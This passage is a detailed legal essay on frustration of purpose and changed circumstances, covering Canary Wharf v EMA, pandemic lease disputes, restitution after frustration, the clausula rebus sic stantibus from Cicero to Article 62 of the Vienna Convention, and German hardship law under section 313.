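- Neither the language of the contract nor the circumstances indicate that the party is still bound.

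Open Casebook's *Reality and Illusion* notes that the phrase "basic assumption" comes from the Uniform Commercial Code and that the Restatement uses it for both impracticability and mistake.

The rule refers to one party's principal purpose, which sounds more generous than the English requirement of a common purpose. The official comment removes most of that difference by requiring the purpose to be so completely the basis of the contract that, as both parties understand, the transaction would make little sense without it. A cab ride to Epsom, for example, would still make sense without a race. Under the comment, a party also cannot get relief merely because the deal has become less profitable or even because it will lose money on it.

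### A headquarters after Brexit

The tenant in *Canary Wharf v. EMA* was the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's medicines regulator. In October 2014 it took a 25-year lease of offices in London's Canary Wharf, with no break clause (a right to end the lease early). After Britain voted to leave the EU, the agency told its landlord in August 2017 that it would treat Brexit as frustrating the lease. Clifford Chance (2019), the landlord's solicitors, put the value of the dispute at £500 million. The trial was in January 2019, before Britain had left, so Marcus Smith first assumed the most extreme outcome, a departure without any agreement.

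The agency mainly argued that EU law would no longer allow it to occupy the building, sublet it or pay the rent. Marcus Smith found no such prohibition. He also held that one would not count under English frustration law, because the lease was governed by English law and the prohibition would come from the law under which the agency was set up. He accepted that a tenant who could not use its premises in any way would have lost enough for frustration, but he thought the EU could have prevented that result, so the agency could not rely on it.

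He took that standard from a 1916 case about an Austrian who rented a flat at Westcliff-on-Sea. When the First World War began, a government order barred enemy aliens from living in the area. The tenant still owed his rent even though he could no longer live in the flat, because he could sublet it or lend it to friends.

As a fallback, the agency argued that it and the landlord had shared the purpose of providing it with a permanent headquarters for 25 years. Marcus Smith agreed that a common purpose can go beyond the written terms. He thought a court looking for one may consider expectations that emerged in negotiations, although it would have to ignore them when interpreting a contract. But he found no common purpose here beyond the lease itself. The agency had wanted a tailor-made building, flexibility and a low rent, while the landlord had wanted a reliable income for as long as possible.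 The landlord had refused the agency's request for a break clause but offered a generous package on the rent.

This part of Marcus Smith's reasoning is not very persuasive by itself, because nearly all parties bargain against each other. He acknowledged that Krell and Henry would have been opponents on price too.

The assignment provisions carry more weight. They set out at length how the agency could transfer the lease or sublet the whole building, on conditions that left the landlord no worse off. The parties had therefore planned for the possibility that the building would stop being the agency's headquarters. If the agency could not find an acceptable replacement, it would have to keep the premises and pay. The 25-year term supports the same conclusion, because something might well force the agency to leave in that time, and it took that risk by signing without a break clause.

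Marcus Smith also found that Brexit was not "relevantly foreseeable" on 5 August 2011, when the parties committed themselves to the lease. The agency still lost because of how he described the event. The agency said the event was Britain's withdrawal from the EU, which the lease did not mention, but he thought it was really the agency's involuntary departure from its building, which the lease covered whatever the cause. A judge can make almost any surprise look like something the parties provided for by describing it broadly enough. His description seems fair here because the lease's provisions were detailed and did not distinguish between reasons for leaving. It would be harder to defend if the lease had contained only a brief standard clause on subletting.

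The agency also complained that it would have to pay for two headquarters. Its rent and service charges in London were about €17.7 million in 2017, roughly 14 per cent of its staff budget. Marcus Smith replied that the EU had approved the London costs years earlier, and that Amsterdam was the new expense. *Brexit*, a note by the law firm Wallace, points out that the judgment does not rule out other claims if the parties contracted before Brexit was foreseeable and their common purpose depended on Britain staying in the EU.

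No appeal court ruled on any of this. Wilberforce Chambers' *Canary Wharf v European Medicines Agency* (2019) reports that Marcus Smith gave permission to appeal on condition that the agency kept complying with the lease during the appeal. The agency lodged its appeal in April 2019 and withdrew it that July. By then, according to the EMA, it had sublet all 284,704 square feet to the office company WeWork until the lease ends in June 2039.

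The agency still carried the risk, though. WeWork, by then bankrupt, stopped paying rent in January 2024. Estates Gazette's *EU faces £450m bill for former Canary Wharf HQ* gives the possible cost as €30 million a year, or €450 million over the rest of the lease. Euronews' *MEPs call on Commission to foot medicines agency's Brexit shortfall* (2024) reports that the agency expected to need money from the EU budget for the rent. By December 2024 the agency had renegotiated the sublease, according to the EMA's *Minutes of the 126th meeting of the Management Board* (2024).

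### Rent during the pandemic

In 2020 governments closed shops, gyms and restaurants, and tenants stopped paying rent for premises they could not open. Their claims were stronger than the agency's because the state had forbidden the business they had rented the space for, but weaker because the closures lasted only months of leases that ran for years.

In *UMNV 205–207 Newbury v. Caffé Nero Americas* (2021), a Massachusetts trial court held that a tenant owed no rent for the roughly three months when the state banned indoor dining. The lease allowed the tenant to use the Boston premises only as a Caffé Nero café, and the judge found that the ban had frustrated the purpose of the lease. The landlord relied on a force majeure clause, but the judge thought the clause dealt with events that made performance impossible, and paying rent had remained possible.

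The result depended in large part on the narrow use clause. Marcus Smith had noticed that such clauses also mattered in older American cases on Prohibition, where some leases allowed tenants only to run a saloon. The agency's lease, by contrast, ruled out certain uses but did not require any particular one.

In *35 East 75th Street Corp. v. Christian Louboutin* (2020), a New York court refused relief to a tenant that sold luxury shoes in Manhattan and complained that the pandemic had emptied the pavements outside. The court reasoned that the shop still existed and could still sell shoes. The tenant's trade had become unprofitable, so its position was much like Hutton's with his steamboat.

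*SVAP III Poway Crossings v. Fitness International* (2023) was a stronger case for the tenant, because California had ordered its gym to close. The state's Court of Appeal still refused relief. It held that frustration of purpose ends a lease, and that the tenant could not keep the premises and stop paying rent. The force majeure clause did not help the tenant, because it excluded failures that could be cured by paying money.

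The Boston and California decisions differ partly in the remedy. The Massachusetts judge was willing to excuse rent for a period, much as the Restatement suspends duties during temporary frustration. A court that can only end a lease or enforce it will usually enforce it, because three months' closure rarely destroys the value of a ten-year lease. English courts have only those two options. In *Bank of New York Mellon v. Cine-UK* (2021), a High Court master (a judge who deals mainly with preliminary matters) rejected the argument that lockdown had temporarily frustrated the leases of a cinema operator, a bingo company and a sports shop. German courts could adjust the rent.

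### The empty school in Brighton

JMW Solicitors' *Stop The Rent* (2026) describes an English ruling of the same year on a much longer closure, that of Voyager House, a purpose-built residential school in Brighton. An education company, SGUK, had taken a 25-year lease in 2007 that made it responsible for repairs and insurance. After the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, the company checked its buildings, and a survey found serious fire safety defects in the school's external cladding. The students left in July 2022 and the company stopped using the school. The landlord sued for more than £9 million in unpaid rent, plus interest, and won without a full trial.

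SGUK argued that new fire safety laws had frustrated the lease. The court replied that the building had needed repair before those laws came into force, so the danger predated the supposed supervening event. The main change was that people now knew about it. New legislation also allowed certain people with an interest in a building to seek an order requiring a landlord to fix such defects, so in one way the law had improved the tenant's position.

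The court also relied on the terms of the lease. One clause required the whole of the premises to be rebuilt if necessary, so the parties had contemplated that the tenant might be without a school for a long time. The landlord had also given no warranty that the premises suited SGUK's purpose or any other. The court concluded that the parties had allocated the risk, and that they had considered fire safety defects or ought to have done. It also rejected the argument about common purpose.

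JMW Solicitors reports that no tenant in England has ever persuaded a court that a lease was frustrated, although the House of Lords accepted in *National Carriers v. Panalpina* that this was possible. The Lords refused relief in that case because a street closure had cut off the tenant's warehouse for only about 20 months of a ten-year lease. The Brighton school stood empty for much longer, so the result there depended more on the allocation of risk.

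### Money that has already changed hands

When a court treats a contract as discharged, one side may already have paid. Henry claimed his £25 deposit back but then withdrew the claim, so the Court of Appeal did not decide whether he was entitled to it.

In *Chandler v. Webster* (1904), another dispute about a room on Pall Mall, the hirer had agreed to pay £141 15s before the procession and had paid £100 when the King fell ill. The court held that he could not recover the £100 and must also pay the other £41 15s. It reasoned that frustration ends a contract only from the moment of the event, so any right that already existed, including the owner's right to the whole price, survived. Henry had fared better because his £50 fell due only on the day the palace announced the postponement, so he did not have to pay it.

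The House of Lords overruled *Chandler* in the *Fibrosa* case of 1942. A Polish company had ordered machinery from a manufacturer in Leeds for £4,800 and paid £1,000 in advance. Germany then invaded Poland, and the manufacturer could no longer deliver. The Lords ordered it to return the £1,000. They accepted that frustration does not undo a contract from the beginning, but held that a buyer can still recover his money if there has been a total failure of consideration.

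*Fibrosa* left two problems. The manufacturer had already spent money on the machines and could keep none of the payment to cover that expense. A buyer who had received even a small part of what he ordered could recover nothing, because the failure of consideration was then not total.

Parliament dealt with both in the Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943. A party can now recover money it paid before the frustrating event and need not pay sums that were already due. The court may let the other side keep or claim something for its expenses in performing the contract, up to the total already paid or due. If the Act had applied in *Chandler*, the hirer would have got back his £100 and owed nothing. If the owner had spent £20 on seating, the court could have let him keep up to £20 of it.

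The expenses rule applies only if money was payable before the event. A supplier who agreed to be paid only at the end cannot use it, however much he has spent. The promoters in *Taylor* would also gain nothing from it, because they were the customers and the hall's owners never received the money spent on advertising.

Judges have a good deal of freedom over the deduction. In *Gamerco v. ICM/Fair Warning* (1995), a Spanish promoter had paid $412,500 in advance for a Guns N' Roses concert in Madrid before the authorities closed the stadium as unsafe. The band's side had spent about $50,000 and the promoter about $450,000. The judge ordered the whole advance returned with no deduction, since the promoter had lost far more.

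Under a separate rule, a party that received a valuable benefit other than money before the event may have to pay a just sum for it, up to its value. In *BP v. Hunt* (1979), which followed Libya's seizure of an oil concession, Mr Justice Robert Goff held that a court must value the benefit in light of the frustrating event. If a fire destroys a half-finished extension, the homeowner has received nothing of value, so the builder gets nothing for the work under this rule.

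The parties can agree on different consequences, and the court must then give effect to their terms. The Act does not apply to some contracts, including most insurance and the charter of a ship for a single voyage. The older common law still governs freight paid in advance on such a voyage, and a merchant usually cannot get it back if the ship is lost on the way.

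## A tacit condition in every promise, and its use in treaties

The *clausula rebus sic stantibus*, Latin for a clause that applies "while things stand thus", is an older doctrine than frustration of purpose and would have freed Henry more directly from paying for his rooms on Pall Mall. Under this doctrine, every promise contains a tacit condition that circumstances stay much the same, so a promisor who stops performing after a large enough change has not broken his promise. The idea began in moral philosophy, and church lawyers made it a legal rule in the Middle Ages. The main European codes of the nineteenth century left it out, but a version survives in the law of treaties.

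### The sword and the madman

In *De Officiis*, a treatise on moral duties from 44 BC, Cicero calls good faith, meaning constancy and truth in promises and agreements, the foundation of justice. But he adds that it can sometimes be right to break a promise or refuse to return a deposit. He reasons that justice requires people above all to do no harm and to serve the common interest, so a person's duty changes when new circumstances alter what those principles require.

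Cicero gives examples near the end of the work. If a man leaves his sword with a friend while sane and demands it back in a fit of madness, Cicero thinks it would be criminal to return it. He also thinks no one should return money to a depositor who is about to make war on their common country. In Greek legend, Agamemnon vowed to sacrifice the most beautiful creature born that year in his kingdom, which turned out to be his daughter Iphigenia. Cicero says he ought to have broken the vow.

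These passages do not mention an unstated condition, though lawyers often treat them as the origin of the clausula. In Cicero's account the promise still exists, but something more important outweighs it. One of his examples involves a promise that was bad from the start, with no change of circumstances. A wise man has promised to dance in the forum in broad daylight in return for an inheritance of a hundred million sesterces. If he thinks such dancing is wrong, he should refuse both the dance and the money, unless he means to give the money to the state in a grave crisis.

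The unstated condition appears about a century later in *De Beneficiis*, the philosopher Seneca's work on gifts and favours. Seneca writes that he can be held to a promise only if circumstances are the same as when he made it, and that "any change makes me free to reconsider the entire case". In his view, a wise man begins everything with the reservation that nothing happens to prevent it. An advocate who promised to plead a case therefore need not do so if it turns out that the case would set a precedent for an attack on his father, and a traveller may stay at home if he hears that robbers are on the road. Neither breaks his word, because the reservation was always part of it.

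Cicero and Seneca would both refuse to return the sword to the madman, but they would disagree about what the promisor owes afterwards. For Cicero, a stronger duty outweighs the promise, so the promisor may still owe the other person something, such as an apology or compensation, whereas for Seneca the promise never covered the case and the promisor owes nothing. Courts mostly follow Seneca when they discharge a contract.

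Seneca was writing about favours, though, and the recipient of a favour has usually paid nothing for it. He recognised that other promises, such as loans, might be different. Zeno, the founder of Stoicism, promised someone a loan of five hundred denarii and still made it after learning that the borrower was of doubtful character. Seneca defends him partly because a lender, unlike a giver, can demand his money back, and partly because the sum was small. Seneca also weighs how much a change matters, and will keep a promise to go out to supper if it is cold but not if it is snowing. A merchant who has paid for two years of shipping has a stronger claim than a dinner host, so a rule for favours does not simply carry over to contracts.

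### From the canonists to the codes

Gratian's *Decretum*, the main medieval collection of church law, included a passage by Augustine on the madman's sword. In an early thirteenth-century note on the word *furens* ("raging") in that passage, the canon lawyer Johannes Teutonicus concluded that all promises carry an unspoken condition that things remain in the same state. Scholars of Roman law were developing a similar maxim, and in the fourteenth century Baldus de Ubaldis, one of the most influential of them, applied it to every promise. Practising lawyers used it in disputes over wills, such as whether a bequest should stand after the beneficiary's conduct changed unexpectedly, and extended it to oaths, statutes, privileges and agreements.

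Thomas Aquinas took up the idea in the *Summa Theologiae*, in answer to the objection that someone who promises a thing and does not do it has lied. He replied that a promisor has an excuse if the promise was plainly unlawful, or if the circumstances of the people or the business have changed. Citing Seneca, he reasoned that the promisor did not lie, because he said what he had in mind and took the due circumstances for granted, and that he is not faithless once those circumstances are gone. This is a good defence against a charge of lying, but it is less clear that it answers a claim for money, since a builder who made a promise sincerely can still owe damages for breaking it.

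Later writers mostly tried to narrow the condition. *Change of Circumstances as Excuse for Contract Performance* (Shyliuk, 2023), a master's thesis at Vilnius University, discusses several of them. The Italian jurist Andreas Alciatus (1492–1550) accepted that a change of circumstances could affect acts that depend on one person's will, but not that it automatically affected agreements, which depend on the will of two. But his German contemporary Ulrich Zasius found the tacit condition in every agreement.

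The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued in *De Jure Belli ac Pacis* (1625), his treatise on the law of war and peace, that a promise contains the condition only if the existing state of affairs was quite clearly the sole reason for the promise. He allowed exceptions where keeping to the words would be unlawful or intolerably burdensome. This moved the burden of argument from the promisee, who under Seneca's rule had to show that nothing relevant had changed, to the promisor, who had to show that the promise depended entirely on what had changed.

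Another approach relied on the purpose of a contract rather than a tacit condition. Jiang and Gordley, in *Causa Concreta and Voluntariness*, attribute it to Leonard Lessius (1554–1623), a Jesuit theologian from the Low Countries. Lessius thought that a party could withdraw if the other side's performance had become useless to him, because the contract no longer served the purpose for which he had made it, but only if withdrawing was not unfair to the other party. Under this test, a bridegroom whose wedding was cancelled could probably not return a suit that the tailor had already cut, but Henry would have had a reasonable case, since Krell got his rooms back undamaged.

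By the eighteenth century the doctrine had begun to resemble modern law. The German jurist Augustin Leyser (1683–1752) accepted that changed circumstances could end a contract on three conditions:

- The party would not have made the promise if the new circumstance had existed at the time.
- That party was not responsible for the change.
- The parties could not have foreseen and prevented it.

Shyliuk adds that Leyser was one of the first to suggest modifying the contract instead of ending it. The Bavarian civil code of 1756 included the clausula with similar limits, and required performance to have become intolerable by an objective standard.

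The drafters of the French civil code of 1804 left out the tacit condition. They compared a contract to a statute, which only its makers can change, and lawyers worried that a general excuse would make contracts unstable. In Germany, Bernhard Windscheid (1817–1892) tried to revive the idea by arguing that the expectations on which people contract, which he called presuppositions, become part of the contract. The German legislature did not adopt his theory, and critics objected that it could let any buyer escape a contract because of a private motive. Paul Oertmann answered this objection in 1921 by counting only presuppositions that both parties shared. German courts took up his approach after inflation destroyed the currency in 1923, and it led to the modern German doctrine of adjusting contracts.

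### Testing the argument

Most of these writers relied on some version of the following reasoning:

1. A promise means what the person who made it could reasonably have intended.
2. Nobody intends a promise to bind him whatever happens.
3. So every promise carries an unstated condition that releases the promisor if circumstances change enough.

The claim about meaning holds only if it refers to what both sides could reasonably have understood. If the promisor's private intention fixed the meaning, nobody could rely on a promise, because the promisee cannot know that intention. Alciatus's distinction is useful here. A court applying the clausula to a will asks only what the dead person would have wanted, and the disappointed beneficiary gave nothing for the bequest. In a sale, the buyer may have reasonably understood that the price would hold even if the seller's costs rose, and may have paid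 extra for that.

The claim that nobody intends an unconditional promise is false as it stands. The "hell or high water" clause in the *GTLK* leases is one counterexample, and Cicero gives a more striking one a few pages after his example of the sword. Carthage had captured the Roman general Regulus and sent him to Rome to negotiate an exchange of prisoners, after he swore to come back if the exchange failed. Regulus advised the Senate against the exchange and then went back to be tortured. His critics argued that an oath extorted by force should not count, but Cicero thought he was right to keep it. The Carthaginians had let him go only because his oath was supposed to bind him even when returning was the worst thing he could do, so an unstated exception for danger would have made it worthless.

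Nearly everyone would plausibly accept some exception to a promise. Even Regulus would presumably have stayed in Rome if the Carthaginians had released him from his oath or if Carthage had ceased to exist. But such exceptions depend on each promise's subject and purpose, so they don't support a single limit on all promises, least of all Seneca's rule that everything must stay as it was.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion has a further problem, because not intending to be liable in some event is different from intending *not* to be liable in it. When Henry and Krell's solicitor exchanged letters, they probably never thought about the King falling ill. Henry did not intend to pay for an empty street, but neither he nor the solicitor intended to free him from paying in that case. The argument requires an intention to exclude liability in the event, and in most hard cases nobody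 had one.

### Fried's objection

In *Contract as Promise*, first published in 1981, the American lawyer Charles Fried holds that contract law rests on the promise principle, by which people impose on themselves obligations that did not exist before (Fried, 2015). Yet in the original text he argued against finding the excuse inside the promise, as the clausula does. If the parties agreed on nothing about an event, he argued, their promise cannot settle who bears the loss, and a judge who claims to find the answer there is inventing it.

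He therefore treated mistake, frustration and impossibility as gaps in the contract, which courts must fill from other sources. They could borrow from the law of accidents, in which a court may leave a loss where it falls if nobody is at fault. They could also use restitution, which requires people to return benefits they should not keep, or some broader idea of fair adjustment between people already involved in a common project. The English Act of 1943 fits this description quite well, since nobody claims that the parties tacitly agreed on the sum a judge deducts for expenses.

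Fried changed his mind about part of this. In the preface to the second edition, he calls his earlier position "altogether too mechanical a view of how language works". General words have implications that their users never thought of. If two people refer to all the prime numbers below a million, they refer to 78,498 numbers, most of which neither has considered. Similarly, a promise may exclude an event that nobody had in mind. He adds that interpreting a contract, like interpreting a constitution, draws on unstated assumptions about what is morally valuable.

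The example of prime numbers supports him up to a point, since it shows that a person's words can cover a case he never thought of. But the definition of a prime number settles whether 7,919 is one, whereas no definition of "rooms to let" settles whether Henry must pay after a cancellation. The interpreter has to decide what a fair reading of the letters would be, as Fried accepts when he calls interpretation a normative exercise. The clausula therefore cannot justify an excuse independently of fairness, because a judge who needs a view about fairness to discover the tacit condition cannot then use that condition to show that the outcome is fair.

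Another worry is that the condition would make promises pointless. People ask for a promise because the other side may later want to do something else. If every change of circumstances released the promisor, the promisee would learn little more from a promise than what the promisor was planning at the time. Seneca's version comes close to this, especially because the promisor himself both invokes the exception and decides whether it applies.

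Defenders of a narrower clausula can reasonably answer that Leyser's conditions exclude changes the promisor caused or could have foreseen and prevented, which are the cases in which promisees most need protection. Under those conditions, a promise still binds the promisor when he gets a better offer, when prices move within the usual range and when he simply changes his mind. The remaining worry is how reliably people can tell a qualifying change from an ordinary one, and whether someone other than the promisor makes that judgment. A court can make it in private disputes, but for most of history governments had no such court for their treaties.

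### The Black Sea

States had long used the argument. According to the Greek historian Polybius, an envoy told the Spartans in 211 BC to abandon their treaty with the Aetolian League because the situation had changed. In the eighteenth century the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel made the tacit condition a standard part of writing on the law of nations, and it remained there after civil lawyers had lost interest. Many treaties had no end date and no procedure for revision, so a government that wanted relief could only persuade the other parties, denounce the treaty or go to war.

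The best-known instance concerns the Treaty of Paris of 1856, which ended the Crimean War. It neutralised the Black Sea, barring Russia and the Ottoman Empire from keeping a war fleet or naval arsenals there. On 31 October 1870, Russia's chancellor, Prince Gorchakov, told the other powers that the Tsar no longer considered himself bound by those terms. He complained that others had already departed from the treaty, for example by allowing Moldavia and Wallachia to unite, and that ironclad warships had made the restriction more dangerous for Russia than anyone had expected in 1856. He chose a favourable moment, when France, one of the victors of 1856, was losing a war against Prussia.

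Britain objected more to Russia acting alone than to the change itself, and the powers met in London. On 17 January 1871 all of them, including Russia, declared that no power can free itself from a treaty or change its terms without the other parties' consent. In March they signed a new treaty that abolished the Black Sea restrictions.

Unlike Gorchakov, the declaration distinguished between arguing that circumstances had changed, which a state could do, and deciding that they had changed enough, which it could not do alone. The two documents can still look like hypocrisy, because Russia got what it wanted and the other powers protected only their dignity. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's World Court, heard a similar claim from France about customs-free zones on the Swiss border. It rejected the claim on the facts and left open whether the doctrine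 was law.

### Article 62

The rule now appears in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980. The United Nations lawyers who prepared the draft dropped the Latin name and the theory of a tacit condition. They preferred an objective rule based on fairness, because every government would be tempted to supply its own version of a fiction about unstated intentions. Their position is closer to Fried's original view than to Aquinas's.

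Under Article 62 the change must be fundamental, must have occurred since the parties concluded the treaty and must be one that they did not foresee. A state may then rely on it to end or leave the treaty only if both of these conditions hold:

- The earlier circumstances were "an essential basis of the consent of the parties" to the treaty.
- The change has the effect of "radically" transforming the extent of the obligations that the parties still have to perform.

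The article also rules out the plea in two situations:

- The treaty establishes a boundary.
- The change results from the complaining state's own breach of the treaty, or of another international obligation that it owes to any party to the treaty.

The requirement about consent resembles the foundation that judges look for after *Krell*, although the circumstances must have mattered to all the parties. The requirement about obligations resembles Lord Radcliffe's test in *Davis*, but it covers only obligations still to be performed, so a state that has already performed everything it owed cannot use Article 62 to take it back. The exclusion for boundaries has a practical reason, since most borders rest on treaties made by governments and in circumstances that no longer exist. A state that could end a treaty may choose to suspend it instead.

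Articles 65 to 68 set out the procedure:

1. The state notifies the other parties in writing, says what it proposes to do and gives its reasons.
2. It waits at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, it may go ahead by sending the other parties a formal instrument.
3. If another party objects, they must look for a peaceful solution, for example through negotiation, arbitration or a court.
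4. If they find none within twelve months, any of them may ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation.

The state can withdraw its notice before it takes effect. The conciliators' report does not bind anyone. The convention gives the International Court of Justice compulsory jurisdiction over some disputes about the most basic norms of international law, but not over disputes about changed circumstances. So the procedure delays a government and requires it to give its reasons, but does not guarantee that anyone else will decide the dispute.

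### Three pleas in court

*Fisheries Jurisdiction* (1973) concerned a 1961 agreement between Britain and Iceland. Britain accepted a 12-mile fishing zone around Iceland. In return, Iceland agreed that either government could take a dispute about any further extension to the International Court. Iceland then announced a 50-mile limit, and Britain sued. Iceland refused to appear, but wrote that the increasing exploitation of its fish stocks had changed the circumstances and ended the agreement.

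The court treated Article 62 as in many respects a statement of existing customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention. It said the plea could succeed only if the change had made performance "something essentially different from that originally undertaken". The court was willing to assume that fishing mattered enormously to Iceland, but the only obligation at issue was to let the court hear the dispute. More efficient trawlers had not made that obligation more burdensome, and the parties had provided for exactly this kind of dispute about extending the limit. As in *Canary Wharf v. EMA*, much depended on how the judges described the question. If they had compared the change with the whole bargain over fishing, Iceland would have had a better argument, though not one that would clearly have won.

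Hungary made a broader plea in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997) to justify ending a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. It pointed to the end of communism, the project's declining profitability, and new knowledge and law about the environment. Hungary had stopped work in 1989 amid environmental protests, and in May 1992 it announced that it was terminating the treaty. Czechoslovakia, meanwhile, had been working on a substitute scheme, and that October it diverted most of the river on its own territory.

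The International Court rejected each of these:

- The political situation in 1977 had been relevant to the treaty, but the aims were electricity, flood control and better navigation. Those aims were not so closely tied to a communist alliance that its end removed the basis of the parties' consent.
- The project might have become less profitable, but not by enough to transform the obligations radically.
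- New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, because the treaty itself contained terms on protecting water quality and nature that the parties could apply to new findings.

Even taken together, the changes did not meet the test. The court added that the stability of treaties requires the plea to succeed only in exceptional cases. It noted that Hungary's termination took effect six days after its notice. The Vienna Convention did not directly govern the 1977 treaty, but the court held that the Convention's procedural articles generally reflect customary law and are based on a duty to act in good faith. It concluded that the treaty was still in force and told the two sides to negotiate.

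The finding on profitability matches what the English and American courts told builders and shipowners, that a contract does not become a different one because it turns out to be a bad bargain. The finding on environmental terms is harder on the state that asks for relief. A treaty with flexible wording is less likely to end when circumstances change, because the parties have already agreed on a way to deal with some changes. That seems right where the wording gives them something definite to do, but less convincing if a vague promise to protect nature is treated as enough to deal with the discovery that the whole project was a mistake.

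The plea succeeded before the European Court of Justice in *Racke* (1998). Under a cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia, the European Community charged lower customs duties on Yugoslav goods. In November 1991, as Yugoslavia collapsed into war, the Community suspended these concessions. Racke, a German importer of wine from Kosovo, received a bill for the higher duties and argued that the suspension had broken the agreement.

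The court held that peace in Yugoslavia, and institutions able to carry out the cooperation across its territory, had been essential to the agreement. It saw no point in continuing trade preferences to encourage cooperation with a state that was breaking up. So both conditions in Article 62 were met to the standard the court applied. Because the customary rules are imprecise, it asked only whether the Community's governments had made a manifest error, a much easier test to pass than the one Hungary faced. Racke was also a private importer challenging the Community in the Community's own court, and Yugoslavia was not there to argue the other side.

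The court also took a relaxed view of procedure. The Community had neither given the notice nor waited the three months that Article 65 requires. The judges said that these specific requirements were not part of customary law, and that the Community had warned in October that it would take restrictive measures. This is hard to reconcile fully with what the International Court had said nine months earlier. Perhaps the fairest reading is that a state must give some warning in good faith, but the exact period binds only parties to the convention.

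### Landmines in 2025

Ukraine raised the argument again in July 2025, when it told the United Nations that it was suspending the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because of the war with Russia. It argued that it had joined in peacetime and that a full-scale invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances. The argument has some merit, because Ukraine gave up the weapon when it expected not to need it, and Russia, which never joined the treaty, was using mines against it on a large scale.

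The treaty's own terms make Ukraine's case difficult. Members promise never to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". A member may withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is engaged in an armed conflict when the notice expires, the withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. The drafters had therefore thought about war and decided that members should remain bound during it. Ukraine could answer that they had not imagined a war on this scale, but that kind of argument failed in *Canary Wharf*. Several other members objected that the treaty does not allow a suspension. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland also feared Russia but were at peace, so they could withdraw on six months' notice and did not need the doctrine.

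## When courts may rewrite the terms for hardship

Article 62 lets a state end, leave or suspend a treaty, but gives nobody the power to rewrite it. Similarly, English judges can enforce a contract or treat it as ended, but cannot set a new price. Judges in Germany, France, China and many other countries can set a new price in cases of hardship, where performance is still possible but the bargain has become unbalanced.

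The threshold for hardship is lower than for frustration. Suppose a manufacturer agrees to supply a part for five years at €100, and a war raises the cost of making it from €90 to €200. Lord Radcliffe's test for frustration would not help the manufacturer, because it would still be making the same part. Under a hardship rule, the court also considers the cost, so the manufacturer has an argument for relief, though it may well lose.

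Frustration ends a contract automatically, even if both sides would rather continue, whereas a party in hardship usually asks to renegotiate. If the talks fail, a court might raise the price to €150 and leave the remaining deliveries in place. German judges may end the contract only if adapting it is impossible or unreasonable. The French and UNIDROIT rules let the judge choose between adapting the contract and ending it.

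### Inflation in Germany

*Hardship in German Codified Private Law* (Rösler, 2007) describes how inflation led German courts to bring back something like the *clausula rebus sic stantibus*, which the Civil Code of 1900 had left out. Prices were 35 times their pre-war level by the end of 1921 and 1,475 times their pre-war level a year later. A seller who had agreed a price in marks might receive almost nothing of value when the buyer paid.

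The Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, first released parties that faced an unreasonable and unforeseen burden, calling this "economic impossibility". The label was awkward because most of these sellers could still deliver. Releasing them also left buyers without the goods.

In 1922 the court turned instead to Oertmann's theory of shared presuppositions, which he called the basis of the transaction (*Geschäftsgrundlage*). In that case, a co-owner of a spinning mill had agreed in May 1919 to sell his share. The buyer was to pay half the price when the share was transferred on 1 January 1920 and the other half in early 1921. By the transfer date the mark had lost 80 per cent of its purchasing power, but the buyer still insisted on the agreed price.

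The Reichsgericht held that a fall in the value of money could be a fundamental change if both sides had assumed that the price and the share would be roughly equal in value. Judges should then adjust the contract, and end it only if no adjustment gave a reasonable result. Rösler doubts that an adjustment would be reasonable on these facts today, because the price would have had to rise steeply in a currency that was still collapsing. He thinks the seller should be able to withdraw. The case established that courts should try adjustment first, but under the modern code it would therefore probably end in termination.

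The Reichsgericht went further in a mortgage case, *RGZ 107, 78* (1923). The owner of land in the former colony of German South West Africa owed 13,000 marks, due in April 1920. The owner transferred 18,980 paper marks to cover the debt and overdue interest and asked the lender to release the mortgage, but the lender refused to accept the depreciated currency. By then the cost of living had risen tenfold, and the land was worth far more paper marks than before.

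German currency law treated a paper mark as equal to a gold one, so the landowner appeared to have paid in full. The Reichsgericht held that section 242 of the Civil Code took precedence over that law. Smits, in *Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch) (selection)*, translates the section as requiring performance "in such a manner as good faith requires". The judges reasoned that the legislature had not foreseen such a collapse when it wrote the currency laws, and that a borrower must normally return money of the same value.

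The Reichsgericht refused to set a general rate. The lower court had to decide whether the mark had already fallen far enough in 1920 to justify revaluation, and then weigh the rise in the land's value, the owner's wealth, the type of land, the taxes on it, and any rent the owner had lost to tenant protection laws. The Reichsgericht also thought it irrelevant whether lawyers in 1920 had recognised any right to revaluation, so the landowner might still owe more after paying what the law seemed to require at the time.

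After the ruling, the fair value of every mortgage in the country could be argued separately. The government soon replaced most of those arguments with a fixed percentage. A decree of February 1924 revalued mortgages at 15 per cent of their gold value, and a statute of 1925 raised the figure to 25 per cent.

### Section 313 of the Civil Code

The German legislature added the doctrine to the code in 2002, as section 313. A party can demand adaptation if all of these are true:

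- Certain circumstances had become the basis of the contract.
- They changed seriously after formation.
- If the parties had foreseen the change, they would not have made the contract or would have made a different one.
- It is unreasonable to hold the party to the unchanged contract, considering everything about the case and especially how the contract or the law allocates the risk.

German courts define the basis of a contract as the assumptions on which the parties built their decision to contract. Both sides must have shared these assumptions, or one side must have held them while the other could recognise them and did not object. This test is somewhat looser than that of English courts, which look for a common purpose. The landlord in *Canary Wharf* wanted only the rent, but it could certainly see that the European Medicines Agency expected to need a London headquarters.

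Section 313 does not cover assumptions that the parties made into terms. Rösler explains that a judge must first apply any price clause, interpret the contract and fill any unintended gap by asking what the parties would have agreed. He admits that this last step is hard to separate from applying the section in practice. In the mortgage case, the Reichsgericht thought it could have reached the same result either way.

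Under the section, a shared assumption that was wrong from the start also counts as a change of circumstances. If the contract cannot be adapted, or adapting it would be unreasonable for one side, the disadvantaged party may withdraw, or give notice if the contract is a continuing one such as a lease.

The code deals with impossibility separately, in section 275, and German lawyers explain the difference with a ring that falls into a lake before the seller can hand it over. The seller could still recover it by draining the lake and searching the mud. But if the ring is worth €1,000 and the search would cost €100,000, the seller may refuse, because the effort is grossly disproportionate to the buyer's interest in having the ring.

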